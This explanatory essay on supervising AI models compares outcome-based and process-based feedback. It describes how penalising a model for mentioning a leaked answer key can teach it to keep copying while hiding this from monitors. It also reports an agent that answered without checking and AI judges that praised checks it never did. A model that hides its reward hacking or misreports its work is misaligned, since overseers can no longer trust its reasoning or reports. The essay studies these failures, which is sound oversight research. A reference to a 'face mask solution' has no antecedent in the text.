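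Suppose a model solves 100 problems, copies 20 of the answers from a leaked key, and mentions the key in its reasoning each time. A developer then adds a grader that penalises every mention of the key. The model can avoid the penalty by not copying or by copying without mentioning the key, and the second option still earns the reward for a right answer. Say after more training it copies 15 answers and mentions the key only once. A reader who counts mentions will think copying has fallen from 20% to 1%, when it has fallen to 15%. Solutions that didn't mention the key used to be the model's own work, but now 14 of the 99 are copies.

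OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct pressure to write reasoning that a grader will like. Rewards for answers can still affect the reasoning indirectly, as they did in Yu and colleagues' small models. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found that when reinforcement learning had made models exploit hints more, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

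A developer therefore has to decide what the model's reasoning is for. Rewarding clear and correct steps makes sense if the reasoning is meant to explain the answer to the user, as a worked solution does for a pupil. But if the developer wants to use it as evidence of what the model is doing, rewarding how it looks makes it less reliable.

### Scoring what an agent did

Inspecting a model's actions avoids relying on what it writes about itself. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a tool that does this for agents that answer questions from an organisation's records. The tool checks what the agent searched, opened and cited, and whether it had permission to see that material.

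The tool first records an ordinary run of the agent and uses it to draft a list of requirements. For example, before claiming that a report doesn't exist, the agent must look in the places where the report would be. A person reviews and corrects this list. Software can then score any later run without an AI judge, and the same trace always gets the same score:

S = (w₁ × A + w₂ × T) × (1 − v)²

Here A is the score for the answer, T is the score for the evidence the agent gathered, and v is the rate at which it broke rules about access or dates. For questions about whether something is missing, the weights w₁ and w₂ are 0.3 and 0.7, because a guess of "no" is often right.

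Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company with 72 people. One question asked whether a page involving an employee, Jamie, had been created on a certain day. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered no. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the evidence, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two AI judges who saw only the question and the agent's reply gave it 0.90 and 0.85. One of them praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date, which it hadn't done.

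This shows how persuasive a false account can be, but it isn't a fair comparison between checking the trace and checking the answer, because the judges had neither the trace nor the correct answer. Anybody with the correct answer would have caught the error without a trace. The answers in Flynt's other two worked examples were also wrong or almost entirely wrong. None of the three shows the problem that most clearly needs a trace, which is a right answer based on evidence the agent should not have used. In Jamie's case, the trace adds the reason for the failure, which a developer would need in order to fix it.

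Flynt's method is more convincing than these first results, which have other oddities. In one example, the agent opened restricted meeting transcripts and committed seven access violations, but its published total of 0.230 is exactly what the formula gives with no penalty. The model's answers also scored lower on two of the three types of question when it had access to the company's records than when it had no records. The model may have searched badly and trusted what it found, or some of the questions may be faulty.

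### The costs of looking

Inspection used to take a lot of human work. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer gives a model one to four words or symbols to learn from, while a worked solution gives it hundreds, which somebody has to write. They also discarded about a fifth of the step labels they collected because raters disagreed or some problems were ambiguous. Software has reduced much of this work. Young paid $48.99 for Claude to judge all 10,276 cases, or about half a cent each. Shao and colleagues needed mathematicians to mark proofs at first, but automated the marking for the last two rounds of training.

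But automated judges can be wrong. The results from Young's two systems differed by 13 percentage points overall and by 43 points on the professor's opinion. The systems also ranked the 12 models differently. Claude placed Qwen3.5-27B seventh, and the other system placed it first. Young did not have people label a sample of cases, so nobody knows which system was more accurate.

Shao and colleagues found that an AI verifier could give a bad proof the right mark but invent the flaws it cited as reasons. They trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and by that model's ratings the quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This probably helped, but it still relied on one AI system to check another.

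Even an accurate judge can create a lot of work if serious violations are rare. Suppose one trace in 100 contains a serious violation, and a judge flags 90% of those traces but also 5% of the rest. In 10,000 traces, it will flag 90 violations and 495 false alarms. Someone has to review all 585, or the developer will punish the agent mostly for things it didn't do.

Checking steps can also penalise sound methods that the checker didn't expect. Palandye and colleagues rewarded a step only if its result matched a step in a reference solution. Suppose a problem asks for the distance around a room 20 feet by 15, and the reference adds the sides to get 35, then doubles that to get 70. A model that doubles each side first gets 40 and 30, then adds them to get 70. Its method is just as good, but only one of its three steps matches. The face mask solution would probably get full marks even though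 its words are wrong, because its numbers are right.

A checker can also penalise longer solutions. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If the checker gives every step a 98% chance of being correct, a five-step solution scores 0.90 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.67, even if both are sound.

GroundEval lets an agent take any route that meets its requirements, but those requirements come from runs that somebody has already seen. An agent that finds good evidence in an unexpected place could lose marks for not looking in the usual one. Like employees who learn what is on the form, an agent could also open all the required documents and ignore their contents.

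Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback otherwise. Their example of the first case is computer chip layout. Engineers can measure how much power and space a chip uses. Judging each step of the design would require an expert in chip layout, who might reject an unfamiliar arrangement that worked better than her own.
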